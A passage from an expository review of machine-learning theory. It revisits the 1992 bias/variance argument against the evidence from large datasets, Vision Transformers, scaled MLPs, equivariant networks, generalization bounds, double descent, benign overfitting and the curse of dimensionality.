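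Geman and colleagues argued that faster or more parallel computers would not help, because the obstacle was the size of the training set needed. They considered learning behaviour as complex as recognizing objects in real scenes "for all practical matters, not feasible". They thought that designers would have to supply suitable representations, and that finding these was harder and more fundamental than studying learning.

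"Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma" is right that faster computing adds no information to a training set of 200 handwritten digits. But computing speed and sample size were less independent than its argument implies, because a large training set is useful only with enough computing power to process it. The paper's neural networks were so slow to train that their results were averaged over 50 training sets instead of the 100 used for nearest neighbours, and over only 10 for the largest network.

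### How large training sets became

Geman and colleagues never estimated how many examples vision would take, so their claim that the number was out of reach rested on a judgement about how much data people could collect. Datasets have since grown enormously.

| Images | Training examples | Multiple of the 1992 training set |
|---|---|---|
| Digits in the 1992 experiments | 200 | 1 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 300 |
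| ImageNet | 1.3 million | 6,500 |
| ImageNet-21k | 14 million | 70,000 |
| JFT | 303 million | 1.5 million |
| LAION-5B | up to 5 billion | 25 million |

The 1992 argument assumed that every example came with a correct answer, which made large collections expensive. Much of the training done since then avoids that expense. A language model learns to predict the next word of a text, and the correct answer is already in the text, so every word is an example. Even the first 100 megabytes of Wikipedia provide millions of examples. That is one of the datasets used to train small models in *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). Images can also provide their own answers if the network has to fill in hidden parts.

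More data would not refute the argument if networks still needed hand-designed structure to use that data. Two later experiments removed much of that structure.

### Vision Transformers

Until about 2020 the leading networks for images were *convolutional*. Each unit takes input from a small neighbourhood of pixels, and the network applies the same weights at every position in the image, so it can learn a pattern in one corner and recognize it in another. Geman and colleagues recommended this kind of built-in structure and cited early examples with approval.

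*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) instead used a *transformer*, a network originally designed for text. Its Vision Transformer cuts an image into square patches, for instance 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, each as large as a whole digit image from 1992. Each patch becomes a list of numbers, to which the network adds a learned code for the patch's position. In every layer, each patch can draw information from any other, near or far. Before training, the position codes do not indicate which patches are neighbours.

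With 1.3 million training images, the Vision Transformer scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size (ResNets). Dosovitskiy and colleagues then trained both types on parts of the JFT collection. A small Vision Transformer did much worse than a ResNet of comparable speed when trained on 9 million images, but better with 90 million or more. After training on all 303 million, the largest Vision Transformer classified 88.55% of ImageNet test images correctly, compared with 87.54% for a large ResNet trained on the same collection, and took about a quarter of the computing to train. They concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias".

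The one-point margin shows that convolution did little harm even at that scale. The position codes in the trained network are stronger evidence against the 1992 conclusion. Patches close to each other had acquired similar codes, as had patches in the same row or column. The network had therefore learned the two-dimensional layout of images from data, the kind of property that Geman and colleagues expected designers to build in.

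The 1992 argument that networks need built-in structure still holds for smaller collections of images. Anyone with a few million images and no access to a network trained on more would have done better with a network that had convolution built in.

### Plain networks at scale

A Vision Transformer still has some built-in structure for images, since it divides them into patches and applies the same weights to each patch. Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023), in *Scaling MLPs*, tested multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which lack this structure because every unit in the first layer receives the whole image. These networks are similar to those of 1992 but have more layers. As with the SVMs that Burges described, shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way would not affect their learning, so they have no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours.

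| Network and training | Correct on CIFAR-10 | Correct on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, trained on the task only | 58.1% | 8.7% |
| The same, with altered copies of the images | 75.4% | 31.7% |
| MLP first trained on 12 million other images, with altered copies | 94.2% | 43.3% |
| The same, averaging over 100 crops of each test image | 95.5% | 51.5% |
| Small ResNet, trained on the task only, with altered copies | 93.2% | 69.7% |

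On CIFAR-10, which consists of small pictures of ten kinds of object, the extra 12 million images made up for the structure that the MLPs lacked. They did not do so on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, although the comparison is a little unfair because the MLPs were given images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels and the ResNet was given them at full resolution. The gain of about eight points from cropping suggests, as Bachmann and colleagues note, that the MLPs had trouble locating objects that were not in the middle of the picture. Convolution largely removes that difficulty.

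Bachmann and colleagues also measured how best to divide additional computing between examples and weights. With 100 times as much computing, an MLP should get about 20 times as many examples and 5 times as many weights, whereas earlier work on transformers had found that both should grow about tenfold. This agrees with the 1992 claim that a learner with less built-in knowledge needs more examples. The computing required was still manageable, since they ran all their experiments on a single graphics processor.

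### The structure that stayed

A defender of the 1992 argument can reply that none of these learners was a blank slate. For the altered copies in the table, for example, a person decided before training that a mirrored or cropped picture of a dog is still a picture of a dog, and the program then generated such variants automatically. This *data augmentation* gives the learner human knowledge about images without changing its architecture. In one comparison, it mattered more than the number of images. An MLP first trained on 12 million images without augmentation scored 69.9% on CIFAR-10, while one trained on CIFAR-10 alone with augmentation scored 75.4%. Augmentation also led the networks to learn more localized features, so they learned from the data part of the structure that is built into a convolutional network.

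The choice of training task is another source of bias. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained a smaller Vision Transformer to predict hidden patches, without labels, before it learned ImageNet. It reached 79.9%, 2 points better than with no earlier training but 4 points worse than after earlier training with labels, so human categories still helped. Image-GPT had even less structure. *On the Bias Against Inductive Biases* (2021) describes it as free of most or all of the usual assumptions about vision. It learned from pixels without labels and reached at most 72% on ImageNet, as Dosovitskiy and colleagues report.

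Architecture may matter more for some abilities than for others. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) cites work by Kamb and Ganguli suggesting that the locality and shared weights of convolution determine whether an image generator can produce new pictures. The source of success is harder to isolate in networks that recognize objects. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compared networks that differed in architecture, training task and data, and found that no single inductive bias explained which object features they shared.

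Building structure into a learner can take very different amounts of work. Elastic matching was a theory of how handwriting varies, while cutting images into patches or mirroring them takes a few lines of code and works for thousands of classes at once. The later results support the claim that learners need some prior structure, but they are strong evidence against the claim that categorization itself must be largely built in.

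### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

*The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) traces the current disagreement to two positions. Richard Sutton, a reinforcement learning researcher, argued in his essay "The Bitter Lesson" that general methods that use more computing power have consistently overtaken hand-encoded knowledge. Goyal and Bengio replied that a learner needs suitable inductive biases to generalize reliably beyond its training conditions, and that scale does not supply them. Their view is close to what Geman and colleagues said about extrapolation.

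The clearest recent tests involve molecules, because physics determines their symmetries exactly. When a molecule rotates, its energy stays the same and the forces on its atoms rotate with it. An *equivariant* network is built to follow this rule, while an ordinary one has to learn it. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained four types of network on up to 34 million molecular samples, ranging from no built-in symmetry to a very detailed version of it. The more symmetry a network had built in, the faster its error fell as computing increased, so its advantage grew with scale. Rewarding an ordinary network for symmetric answers did not give the same benefit.

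If this holds generally, more data will not always remove the advantage of built-in structure. But Ngo and Ravanbakhsh used only models that fitted on one graphics processor, and they left out standard transformers because these were unstable in training. They also report a contrary result by Brehmer and colleagues, who found that ordinary networks with data augmentation and enough computing matched equivariant ones. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026) describes a trend towards relaxing or dropping exact symmetry in molecular work, and calls for more systematic comparisons with augmentation. The finding may also apply less to photographs and sentences, where hardly anything is as exact as the rotational symmetry of molecules.

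Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025) proved in *Drawback of Enforcing Equivariance and its Compensation via the Lens of Expressive Power* that building symmetry into a two-layer network can also reduce the range of functions it can represent at a given size. A larger network makes up for the loss, and its set of candidate functions can still have fewer dimensions than the original network's would without the symmetry. In the terms of the 1992 argument, a designer can then lower the variance without accepting a lasting statistical bias.

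When a symmetry has a fixed number of variants, building it into a network should, in theory, divide the number of examples needed by the number of variants. *Measuring the Symmetry--Data Exchange Rate* (2026) sets out to test this claim. A task unaffected by quarter turns has four variants, so a network with this symmetry built in would need a quarter as many examples. This reduction matters much more when each example requires a laboratory experiment than when the examples are pictures from the web.

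Teney and colleagues looked for useful structure in language models by letting training choose the shape of two simple functions inside a transformer, described by 128 numbers in all. They then trained new models with these functions fixed. The tuned functions did better than the standard ones on all seven datasets of prose, program code and mathematics, but those tuned on mathematics did worse than the standard ones on prose. The study covered more than 6,000 models, all of them small (40 to 120 million weights), so the gains may not hold for larger models. The results suggest an answer to Geman and colleagues' worry that the right biases are very hard to find, since here a program found them from data.

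### Learning from few examples

Geman and colleagues anticipated the objection that brains learn quickly. Children often remember a new word after hearing it once or twice, and Geman and colleagues attributed this to the structure that brains already have. Current networks need far more examples when they start from nothing, and Teney and colleagues still call the best language models "data-hungry".

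The comparison changes if it counts only the examples used after the first round of training. Dosovitskiy and colleagues gave their largest network, already trained on JFT, 19 new visual tasks, including some with medical and satellite images. With 1,000 examples per task, it averaged 77.6%. A thousand examples is still far more than one or two. But by then the network had the good representation that Geman and colleagues said a quick learner must have, and it had learned most of that representation from examples.

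It is also unclear how many examples a person has had. Someone who saw one new image every second for 16 hours a day would need about 14 years to see 303 million. Nearly all of those images would be unlabeled, whereas every image in JFT had a label.

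## Whether a model may have more parameters than examples

The largest network in the 1992 experiments had about 6,400 weights and was trained on 200 digits. By a rule of thumb of the time, it needed about ten training examples per weight, or 64,000. The rule had some support from learning theory, and it made large networks look unpromising because the data they needed seemed to grow in proportion to their size. Networks with many more weights than examples have since worked well, and researchers disagree about how much of the older theory has to change.

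### Baum and Haussler's bound

In *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?* (1989), Baum and Haussler applied VC theory to networks of threshold units, which output +1 or −1 depending on whether a weighted sum of their inputs passes a threshold. The proof starts by counting the ways to give m examples one of two labels. There are 2ᵐ such labellings, and a network with W weights and N units can produce at most (eNm/W)ᵂ of them, where e is about 2.718. As m grows, 2ᵐ grows exponentially, while the bound grows only as a fixed power of m. With enough examples, the network can match only a tiny share of the possible labellings, so a good fit is unlikely to be luck.

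Consider a network with 98 inputs, 100 hidden units and one output unit, which has 10,001 weights if each threshold counts as one. On a million examples it can produce at most about 10⁴⁴'⁴⁰⁰ of the 10³⁰¹'⁰⁰⁰ possible labellings. A particular rule that errs on more than 10% of new cases fits all million examples with a probability below 0.9¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴⁵'⁸⁰⁰. Multiplying the two figures suggests that almost certainly no bad rule will fit. This is only a sketch, because the labellings the network can produce depend on which examples were drawn. The full proof handles that problem and also allows some training errors, at the price of a larger sample:

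m ≥ (32W/ε) ln(32N/ε).

If a network gets at least a fraction 1 − ε/2 of that many examples right, it will almost certainly get at most a fraction ε of new examples wrong. For the network above and an error rate of 10%, the formula gives about 33 million examples.

Baum and Haussler called the constant 32 an overestimate and suspected that the logarithm was unnecessary in practice. Without the constant and the logarithm, the formula becomes W/ε, or 100,000 examples for this network. That matches the rule of ten examples per weight, which Bernard Widrow had suggested from experience.

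They also proved a lower bound for networks with one hidden layer. With fewer than about 3,100 examples, any algorithm that trains the network above has, for some data sources, at least a 1% chance of an error over 10%, even though some setting of the weights makes no errors. For between 3,100 and 33 million examples, neither theorem establishes whether there are enough.

The rule of thumb sharply limited the size of networks. For the earlier task of telling 3s from other digits with the 60,000 training images of MNIST, it allows 6,000 weights at 10% error, enough for seven hidden units that are each connected to every pixel. At 1% error it allows 600 weights, fewer than the 785 in a single such unit.

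Designers often chose a large network anyway, because they didn't know in advance how complicated the answer would be. Baum and Haussler's 1989 theory partly allowed for this. If training sets most of the weights to zero, the W in their formula counts only the remaining ones, and the network's original size enters only through the logarithm. If the 10,001 weights are what remains of a network with a million connections, the requirement rises from 33 million examples to about 77 million, even though the original network is about a hundred times larger.

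### Why support vector machines looked safer

Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, presented a machine that seemed to avoid the problem. It converts each input into a much longer list of features and separates the two classes with a flat boundary in the space of those features. If the features are all products of two pixels, an MNIST image has 307,720 of them, about five for every training image. The rule of ten examples per weight would require about three million images for this machine.

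A support vector machine limits overfitting by choosing, of all the boundaries that separate the training examples, the one with the widest empty margin on either side. Only the examples at the edge of the margin, the support vectors, determine where this boundary lies. If someone removes any other example and trains the machine again, the boundary stays where it was and the machine still classifies the missing example correctly. The machine can therefore misclassify a left-out example only if it was a support vector. If typically 1,200 of 60,000 examples are support vectors, the expected error is at most about 2%, however many features there are.

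This estimate is often loose and holds only on average over training sets, so it doesn't provide the guarantee that Burges found lacking. But it gave SVM users a quantity they could check after training and a reason to accept a huge number of features, while neural networks had no estimate as convenient.

Yann LeCun worked in the same Bell Labs group as Vapnik. He told Mitchell on the podcast *Machine Learning* that neural networks lost their central place in the field to kernel methods and probabilistic graphical models and became a "topic of mockery". He thinks people favoured methods whose theory was easier, even though neural networks already worked well, and he calls this "completely wrong methodologically". LeCun is hardly a neutral witness, but he had results to support his view. In *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (1989), he and his colleagues trained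 a convolutional network with 9,760 adjustable weights on 7,291 digits, and it misread about 5% of 2,007 new ones. Under the rule of thumb, the network would have needed nearly 200,000 training digits.

### What the bounds prove

Baum and Haussler's theorems do not imply that LeCun's network should have failed. Like the figures from the formula of Blumer and colleagues, the 33 million examples in the worked case are enough but may be far more than necessary, partly because the guarantee covers settings of the weights that no training procedure would reach. The lower bound does prove failure, but only for data sources chosen to be difficult, and even for those it is 3,100 examples, less than a third of the number of weights.

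Bartlett (1996), in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important*, tried to close the gap from the theoretical side. He noted that VC bounds seemed loose, since networks often did well with far fewer examples than weights. VC dimension considers only the sign of each output. Bartlett used a stricter measure, the *fat-shattering dimension*, which counts a labelling only if the network can produce it by a margin γ. A two-layer network with unlimited hidden units has an infinite VC dimension. But if the magnitudes of the weights entering each unit add up to no more than A, its fat-shattering dimension is finite and grows roughly as A⁶/γ⁴ times the logarithm of the number of inputs, regardless of the number of hidden units.

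Small weights help because a unit with small weights responds almost linearly to its inputs, so even a large network behaves much like a simple weighted sum. The result also gave a reason for two common habits, penalizing large weights and stopping training early. It was less useful for calculating actual sample sizes, because they grow so quickly with A. Doubling A multiplies the sample size for a two-layer network by 64. With three layers, the exponent rises from 6 to 12, so doubling A multiplies the sample size by 4,096.

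### Early evidence from oversized networks

In *Overfitting in Neural Nets* (2000), Caruana, Lawrence and Giles still described it as conventional wisdom that networks with too many hidden units generalize poorly. They first fitted polynomials and networks to 21 noisy points from a sine curve. A polynomial of order 20 passed close to the points but swung wildly between them. A network with 50 hidden units had 151 weights, about seven times the number of points, yet it gave a smooth and fairly accurate curve even when trained to completion.

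Then they trained networks with between 2 and 800 hidden units on seven problems, including pronouncing English text, controlling a robot arm and steering a car. The training sets had only 100 to 1,000 examples, while the largest networks had about 100,000 weights. They stopped training when performance on new cases was best. The largest networks did worse than smaller ones on only three of the seven problems, and the difference was so small that it took many runs to confirm. Using a network that was slightly too small usually hurt performance more than using one that was far too large.

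To find out why, Caruana and colleagues followed an 800-unit network as it learned to pronounce text, and compared its predictions with those of the best smaller networks. Its predictions most closely matched those of the best 10-unit network at first, then the best 25-unit network, then the best 50-unit network, and so on. Training starts with small weights and needs many updates to make them large, so a big network learns simple rules before complicated ones. Stopping training early therefore gives roughly what a smaller network would have learned.

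The training method also mattered. On one test problem, *conjugate gradient*, a faster method than ordinary backpropagation, fitted the training data better but overfitted badly. Since both methods had the same weights available, this strongly suggests that the number of weights is the wrong thing to look at. It does not show that a network can fit noisy data *exactly* and still do well on new data, because the seven-problem comparison relied on early stopping.

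### Random labels

In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017) trained an image network with about 1.65 million weights on the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10. With the correct labels, the network fitted the training set perfectly and classified about 89% of new pictures correctly. Its accuracy on new pictures was still about 86% without data augmentation or a penalty on large weights. When they replaced every training label with a random one, the network again fitted all 50,000 pictures, but its accuracy on new pictures fell to about 10%, the same as guessing.

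A guarantee that covers every rule the network can represent must also cover the one it learned from random labels, which got a perfect training score but is wrong on 90% of new pictures. Such a guarantee therefore can't usefully limit the error of the same network trained on correct labels. The experiment ruled out this kind of explanation, of which the VC bound is the best-known example. It also showed that augmentation and weight penalties helped but were not what kept the network from failing.

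Zhang and colleagues proved that even a two-layer network with only 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n different examples with d inputs each. The construction uses d weights to project the examples onto a line where no two coincide. Another n weights set the points at which the n hidden units switch on, one just before each example. Since a unit doesn't affect the examples before its switching point, one can set the n output weights from left to right, each to the value that fits its own example. For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 inputs per picture, this takes 103,072 weights.

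### Double descent

In the classical picture, error on new cases follows a U-shaped curve, falling as a model grows and then rising as it begins to fit noise. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *Reconciling Modern Machine-Learning Practice and the Classical Bias–Variance Trade-off*, found that error can fall again as the model grows further. In one experiment they trained networks with a single hidden layer on 4,000 MNIST digits. Each digit has ten target outputs, so a network had 40,000 numbers to match. Error peaked at about 40,000 weights, where the network was just large enough to match them all, and fell again in larger networks. Belkin and colleagues found similar curves for collections of decision trees and for random features, a method related to kernel machines.

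Linear regression gives the same shape, which one can calculate exactly. Suppose there are 100 examples, the inputs are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, and the outputs contain noise with variance 1. When several settings of the weights fit the data perfectly, the learner takes the one with the smallest sum of squares. With p weights, the variance of its predictions is p/(99 − p) for p below 99, and 100/(p − 101) for p above 101.

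| Weights | Variance of the predictions |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 102 | 100 |
| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |

With about 100 weights, there is at most one way to fit the data exactly, and it usually needs very large weights that cancel each other only on the training examples. With 1,000 weights there are many exact fits, and the smallest has moderate weights. But low variance alone does not make a learner accurate. In this example, the learner with 1,000 weights recovers on average only a tenth of the true rule, because the data contain no information about the other directions. Its variance is low partly because all its predictions are close to zero.

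Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, found the peak in modern networks. They trained ResNets of increasing width on CIFAR-10 with some labels deliberately wrong. Test error fell, rose near the width at which the network could just fit its training set, and then fell again. More data could even increase error, because it moves the peak to larger models. Some translation models did worse when trained on 18,000 sentence pairs than on 4,000. The peak was strongest with wrong labels, and early stopping helped mainly near it, which may be why Caruana and colleagues did not see it.

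Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) dispute part of this account in *A U-turn on Double Descent*. They re-examined the trees, boosting and linear regression in the earlier work and argued that the experimenters had increased model size in two different ways, switching from one to the other at the peak. When they measured the number of parameters a model effectively uses on new inputs, the curves had the traditional U shape. Their analysis did not cover deep networks. If they are right, the only mistake in the older curve was plotting it against the raw number of parameters.

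### Variance in wide networks

Geman and colleagues had measured bias and variance separately, but none of these experiments did. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (Neal, 2019) reports work that did. Neal and his colleagues trained networks of increasing width on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers, repeating the training to see how much the predictions changed. Bias fell with width, as expected, but so did variance. The result held even on a small MNIST training set, where one would expect large networks to do worst.

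They also split the variance into a part that comes from the random starting weights and a part that comes from the choice of training examples. The part from the starting weights was considerable in networks too small to fit their data, and fell steadily with width in larger ones. In wide networks the total variance was much lower, and most of it came from the choice of examples. Some of their curves had a hump at small widths, which Neal relates to the peak in double descent.

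Neal then re-examined the 1992 measurements and concluded that they were never strong evidence for a trade-off as the number of weights grows. In light of the later results, the dip in variance in the largest networks measured in 1992 looks like the start of the general pattern.

This removes one support for the 1992 argument, the claim that very flexible learners must have high variance, but leaves the argument about sample size largely intact. A wide network with low variance can still be wrong because its examples contain too little information, and nobody has shown that width can make up for what is missing.

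### How an exact fit to noise can be harmless

A small example shows how a model can reproduce every error in its data and still predict well. Suppose a model is fitted to 100 noisy measurements of one length, which average 20 centimetres. It has one shared weight, a, which affects every prediction, and 100 private weights, each of which affects the prediction for only one measurement. These 101 weights can fit the 100 measurements perfectly in many ways. In one of them, a is zero and each private weight stores its own measurement, so the model predicts zero for any new measurement.

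The setting with the smallest sum of squares is very different. Each private weight must equal its measurement minus a, so the learner minimizes a² plus the sum of (measurement − a)², which gives a = 2,000/101, or 19.8 centimetres. The private weights absorb the noise and have no effect on new cases. Both settings fit the training data perfectly, so a bound that covers all perfect fits has to allow for the bad one.

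Ordinary training finds the good fit without anyone having to specify it. If all the weights start at zero, each correction for one measurement changes the shared weight and that measurement's private weight by the same amount. The shared weight therefore always equals the sum of the private weights, and the only exact fit with that property has a = 19.8.

*Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2020) gives the general conditions for this. Roughly, the true rule must depend on a few directions in which the inputs vary a lot, and the inputs must vary slightly in many other directions, far more than there are examples. These weak directions then absorb the noise, as the private weights did. In the regression table above, all directions are equally strong, so at 1,000 weights the noise does no harm, but most of the true rule is also lost.

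Deep networks probably fall short of this ideal. In *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) found that networks trained to fit noisy labels exactly usually lose some accuracy that more data does not restore, though far less than classical theory suggests. They call this "tempered" overfitting.

### Whether the older theory already covers this

In *Deep Learning Is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), Andrew Gordon Wilson argues that these findings don't require a new theory of generalization and aren't unique to neural networks. He recommends a very flexible model with a *soft* inductive bias, meaning that it can represent complicated rules but is biased toward simple ones that fit the data equally well. One example is a high-order polynomial fitted with a penalty that increases with the order of each term. It can fit noise, but still gives a smooth curve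 when the data are smooth.

The theory he has in mind is old. Give every rule a prior weight before seeing any data, for example 2⁻ᴷ for a rule that takes K bits to write down in a fixed code. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule satisfies

error ≤ training error + √[(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m],

where m is the number of examples. If all the rules in a finite class have the same weight, this becomes essentially the textbook bound that Neal quotes, with the logarithm of the number of rules in place of K ln 2. Baum and Haussler had mentioned counting arguments of this kind in 1989, as the simpler predecessors of the VC method they were using.

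With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a rule of 1,000 bits has an error at most 8 percentage points above its training error. For 10,000 bits the margin is 26 points. The margin does not depend on the number of weights in the network that computes the rule. The bound also accounts for the experiment of Zhang and colleagues. Specifying 50,000 random labels of ten kinds takes about 166,000 bits, and a rule that reproduces them is at least that long. The margin then exceeds 100 points, so the bound guarantees nothing for a network that fits these labels, and such a network does fail on new examples.

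Wilson argues convincingly against the claim that deep networks contradict learning theory. But the bound requires the trained network to have a short description, and it doesn't explain why training on photographs or text should lead to such a network. Two possible reasons are the bias toward compressible functions that Mingard and colleagues found in untrained networks and the small starting weights that Caruana and colleagues pointed to. Wilson accepts that deep learning is distinctive in other ways, above all in how it learns its own representations of the data.

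Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026) write in *High-Dimensional Statistics* that the extremely large numbers of parameters in AI systems challenge the assumptions of classical statistical theory. The classical theory they describe assumes a fixed, small number of features and plentiful data, which is not the theory Wilson defends, so this is not a disagreement with him. They also conclude from two decades of work that a large number of dimensions is rarely the basic obstacle if the problem has enough structure, which is close to Wilson's view. They are cautious about the role of training itself, and say only that noise and hidden preferences in the optimization can sometimes improve results.

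## The curse of dimensionality and the expected rate of learning

Statistical theory also limits how fast a learner's error can fall as its training set grows. If the learner assumes only that the right answer is a smooth function of the input variables, each additional variable lowers that limit. For an image with thousands of pixel values, the error could barely fall. Real learners do far better, so at least one assumption behind the limit must be wrong for images.

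### Cells in a grid

The mathematician Richard Bellman coined the phrase "curse of dimensionality" while working on dynamic programming, which solves problems with many successive decisions by computing a value for every possible state. Dividing the range of each variable into ten intervals gives ten cells for one variable, a hundred for two, and ten billion for ten.

A lookup table with one entry per cell needs at least one example in every cell. JFT's 303 million images could fill less than a third of the cells for nine inputs, and an MNIST image has 784 inputs. Statisticians wanted to know how much a preference for smooth functions reduces the number of examples needed.

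### Stone's rates

*Optimal Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Estimators* (Stone, 1980) considered the problem of estimating a function of d inputs at one point from n noisy examples. The function has a known degree of smoothness, p, where p = 2 means roughly that its slope changes only gradually. Stone proved that the best achievable error shrinks in proportion to n^(−p/(2p+d)). *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression* (Stone, 1982) extended this rate to the average error over a whole region. For squared error the exponent doubles, so with p = 2 the rate is n^(−4/(4+d)).

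Stone's rate is a *minimax* rate, meaning the fastest rate that a single learning method can guarantee for every function in the class. Devroye's theorem shows that no such rate exists across all data sources, so Stone could prove one only by restricting the class to smooth functions.

His proof adds a small bump to one of these functions. For p = 2, the bump is about n^(−1/(4+d)) wide, and its height is about the square of its width, since a taller one would not be smooth enough. The examples that land on the bump are too few and too noisy for a learner to tell reliably whether it is there. In one of the two cases, with or without the bump, the learner's prediction at that point will therefore often be wrong by at least half the bump's height. The table gives rough sizes for a million examples spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 1, with a noise variance of 1.

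| Inputs | Width of the bump | Height of the bump | Examples on the bump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.004 | 63,000 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 52 |
| 100 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 2 |

With 100 inputs, a million examples can miss a bump almost as wide as the cube itself.

Stone achieved the rate with a simple method, which fits a polynomial to the examples near the point in question. A more sophisticated method can't improve on this rate across the whole class. It can do better only if the true function has some further property that the method exploits.

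### The same rate for kernel regression

Bengio and LeCun quote the rate for kernel regression, which predicts an output by averaging the outputs of nearby examples. If s is the *bandwidth*, or width of the kernel, the expected error apart from noise is

error = C₁/(nsᵈ) + C₂s⁴,

where C₁ and C₂ do not depend on n. The variance is C₁/(nsᵈ), because a window of width s contains about nsᵈ examples and the variance of an average falls in proportion to the number of examples in it. The squared bias is C₂s⁴. Within the window, a steady slope raises the outputs on one side as much as it lowers them on the other, so only the curvature distorts the average. That distortion grows as s², and squaring it gives s⁴.

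To find the width with the lowest total error, set the derivative with respect to s to zero:

−dC₁/(nsᵈ⁺¹) + 4C₂s³ = 0, so sᵈ⁺⁴ = dC₁/(4C₂n).

The best bandwidth is therefore proportional to n^(−1/(4+d)). With this bandwidth, the variance and the squared bias both shrink as n^(−4/(4+d)), the minimax rate for p = 2. Halving the error takes 2^((4+d)/4) times as much data.

| Inputs | Data needed to halve the error | Reduction in error from ten times the data |
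|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 times | 84% |
| 10 | 11 times | 48% |
| 100 | 67 million times | 8% |
| 784 (MNIST) | 2 × 10⁵⁹ times | 1.2% |
| 150,528 (ImageNet) | about 10¹¹'³²⁹ times | 0.006% |

Bengio and LeCun also compare how many examples problems of different dimension need to reach the same error. If a problem with one input needs n₁ examples, one with d inputs needs on the order of n₁^((4+d)/5). A task that needs 100 examples with one input would need about 400,000 with ten inputs and 4 × 10⁴¹ with a hundred. They give a similar formula for nearest-neighbour classifiers, whose excess error with n examples shrinks roughly as n^(−2/d). Halving that excess error takes 32 times the data with ten inputs and about 10¹⁵ times with a hundred.

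### From the rate to a prediction about AI

These figures seem to support a strong conclusion:

1. If a learner assumes only smoothness, its worst-case error can't shrink faster than n^(−4/(4+d)).
2. In vision and language, d is in the thousands, because an image has thousands of pixel values and a few pages of text have thousands of characters.
3. So more data will bring almost no improvement in vision or language.

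Taken literally, the rate gives absurd results even for MNIST. If the error of the SVM that misclassifies 1.4% of the test digits had always fallen at the rate for 784 inputs, it would have been only about 1.5% after training on a single image, which shows just one of the ten digits. The comparison is rough, since the rate applies to squared error and large samples, but 784 is clearly the wrong number to put into the formula.

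Bengio and LeCun instead used the rate to argue against methods that rely on nearby examples. They immediately added that if the data lie on a lower-dimensional surface, only that surface's dimension matters.

### Intrinsic dimension

Suppose a program takes one drawing of a 7 and produces new pictures by sliding it sideways and tilting it. Each picture has 784 pixel values, but two numbers, the shift and the angle, determine all of them. The pictures therefore form a curved two-dimensional surface, or *manifold*, inside the space of all possible images, and their *intrinsic dimension* is 2. A nearest-neighbour classifier uses only the distances between images, so the other 782 dimensions do not affect it.

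Bengio and LeCun did not think this would make local methods work on hard tasks. Six numbers are enough to describe how a letter is shifted, rotated, stretched and slanted, but elastic distortions, stroke widths and writing styles add many more, and a cluttered background can add any number. The manifolds are also strongly curved. As a W slides sideways across the image, a pixel in its lower half turns from white to black and back four times. A U has more pixels in common with an O in the same place than with another U a few pixels away.

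Local methods have to cover such a manifold with patches small enough to be nearly flat, and each patch needs its own examples. If the manifold has radius R and the patches have radius r, this can take about (R/r)ᵈ patches, where d is now the intrinsic dimension. Even with patches half the radius of the manifold, this is about a thousand patches for d = 10 and a trillion for d = 40.

Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated the intrinsic dimension of the standard image collections of the time. Their method uses how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from an image. If doubling the radius gives four times as many neighbours, the data are locally two-dimensional, and if it gives eight times as many, they are three-dimensional. The table gives the range of their estimates for different numbers of neighbours,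 and the last column shows the kernel-regression rate calculated from those estimates.

| Dataset | Inputs | Estimated intrinsic dimension | Data needed to halve the error at that dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 7–13 | 7–19 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 13–26 | 19–180 times |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 26–43 | 180–3,400 times |

The true dimension of a photograph collection is unknown, so Pope and colleagues first tested the method on artificial pictures of dogs. A trained image generator produced each picture from 128 numbers, and they let only ten of the numbers vary. The estimates were around ten, as expected.

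They used the same generator to find out which kind of dimension affects learning, training convolutional networks to distinguish two breeds of dog, basenjis and beagles. The networks needed more examples to reach a given error when more of the generator's numbers were free to vary. The number of examples needed hardly changed when the pictures grew from 16 by 16 to 256 by 256 pixels with the same 128 numbers free. This is not very surprising, because enlarging a picture by repeating its pixels adds no information, but it contradicts the premise that each additional input makes learning harder.

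The results for real images were less consistent. Sample complexity broadly followed intrinsic dimension across MNIST, house numbers, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but some of the curves crossed when the training sets were small. Pope and colleagues concluded that other properties of the data also affect sample complexity. Their estimates of intrinsic dimension depend on how many neighbours the method uses and on the assumption that images lie on or near a smooth manifold, which nobody can verify directly.

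Low intrinsic dimension refutes the crude argument, but it does not explain how well networks learn from photographs. The JFT collection has about 230 times as many images as ImageNet. At an intrinsic dimension of 43, a learner that relied only on smoothness would need 15 times more images than JFT contains to halve its error.

### Smoother functions

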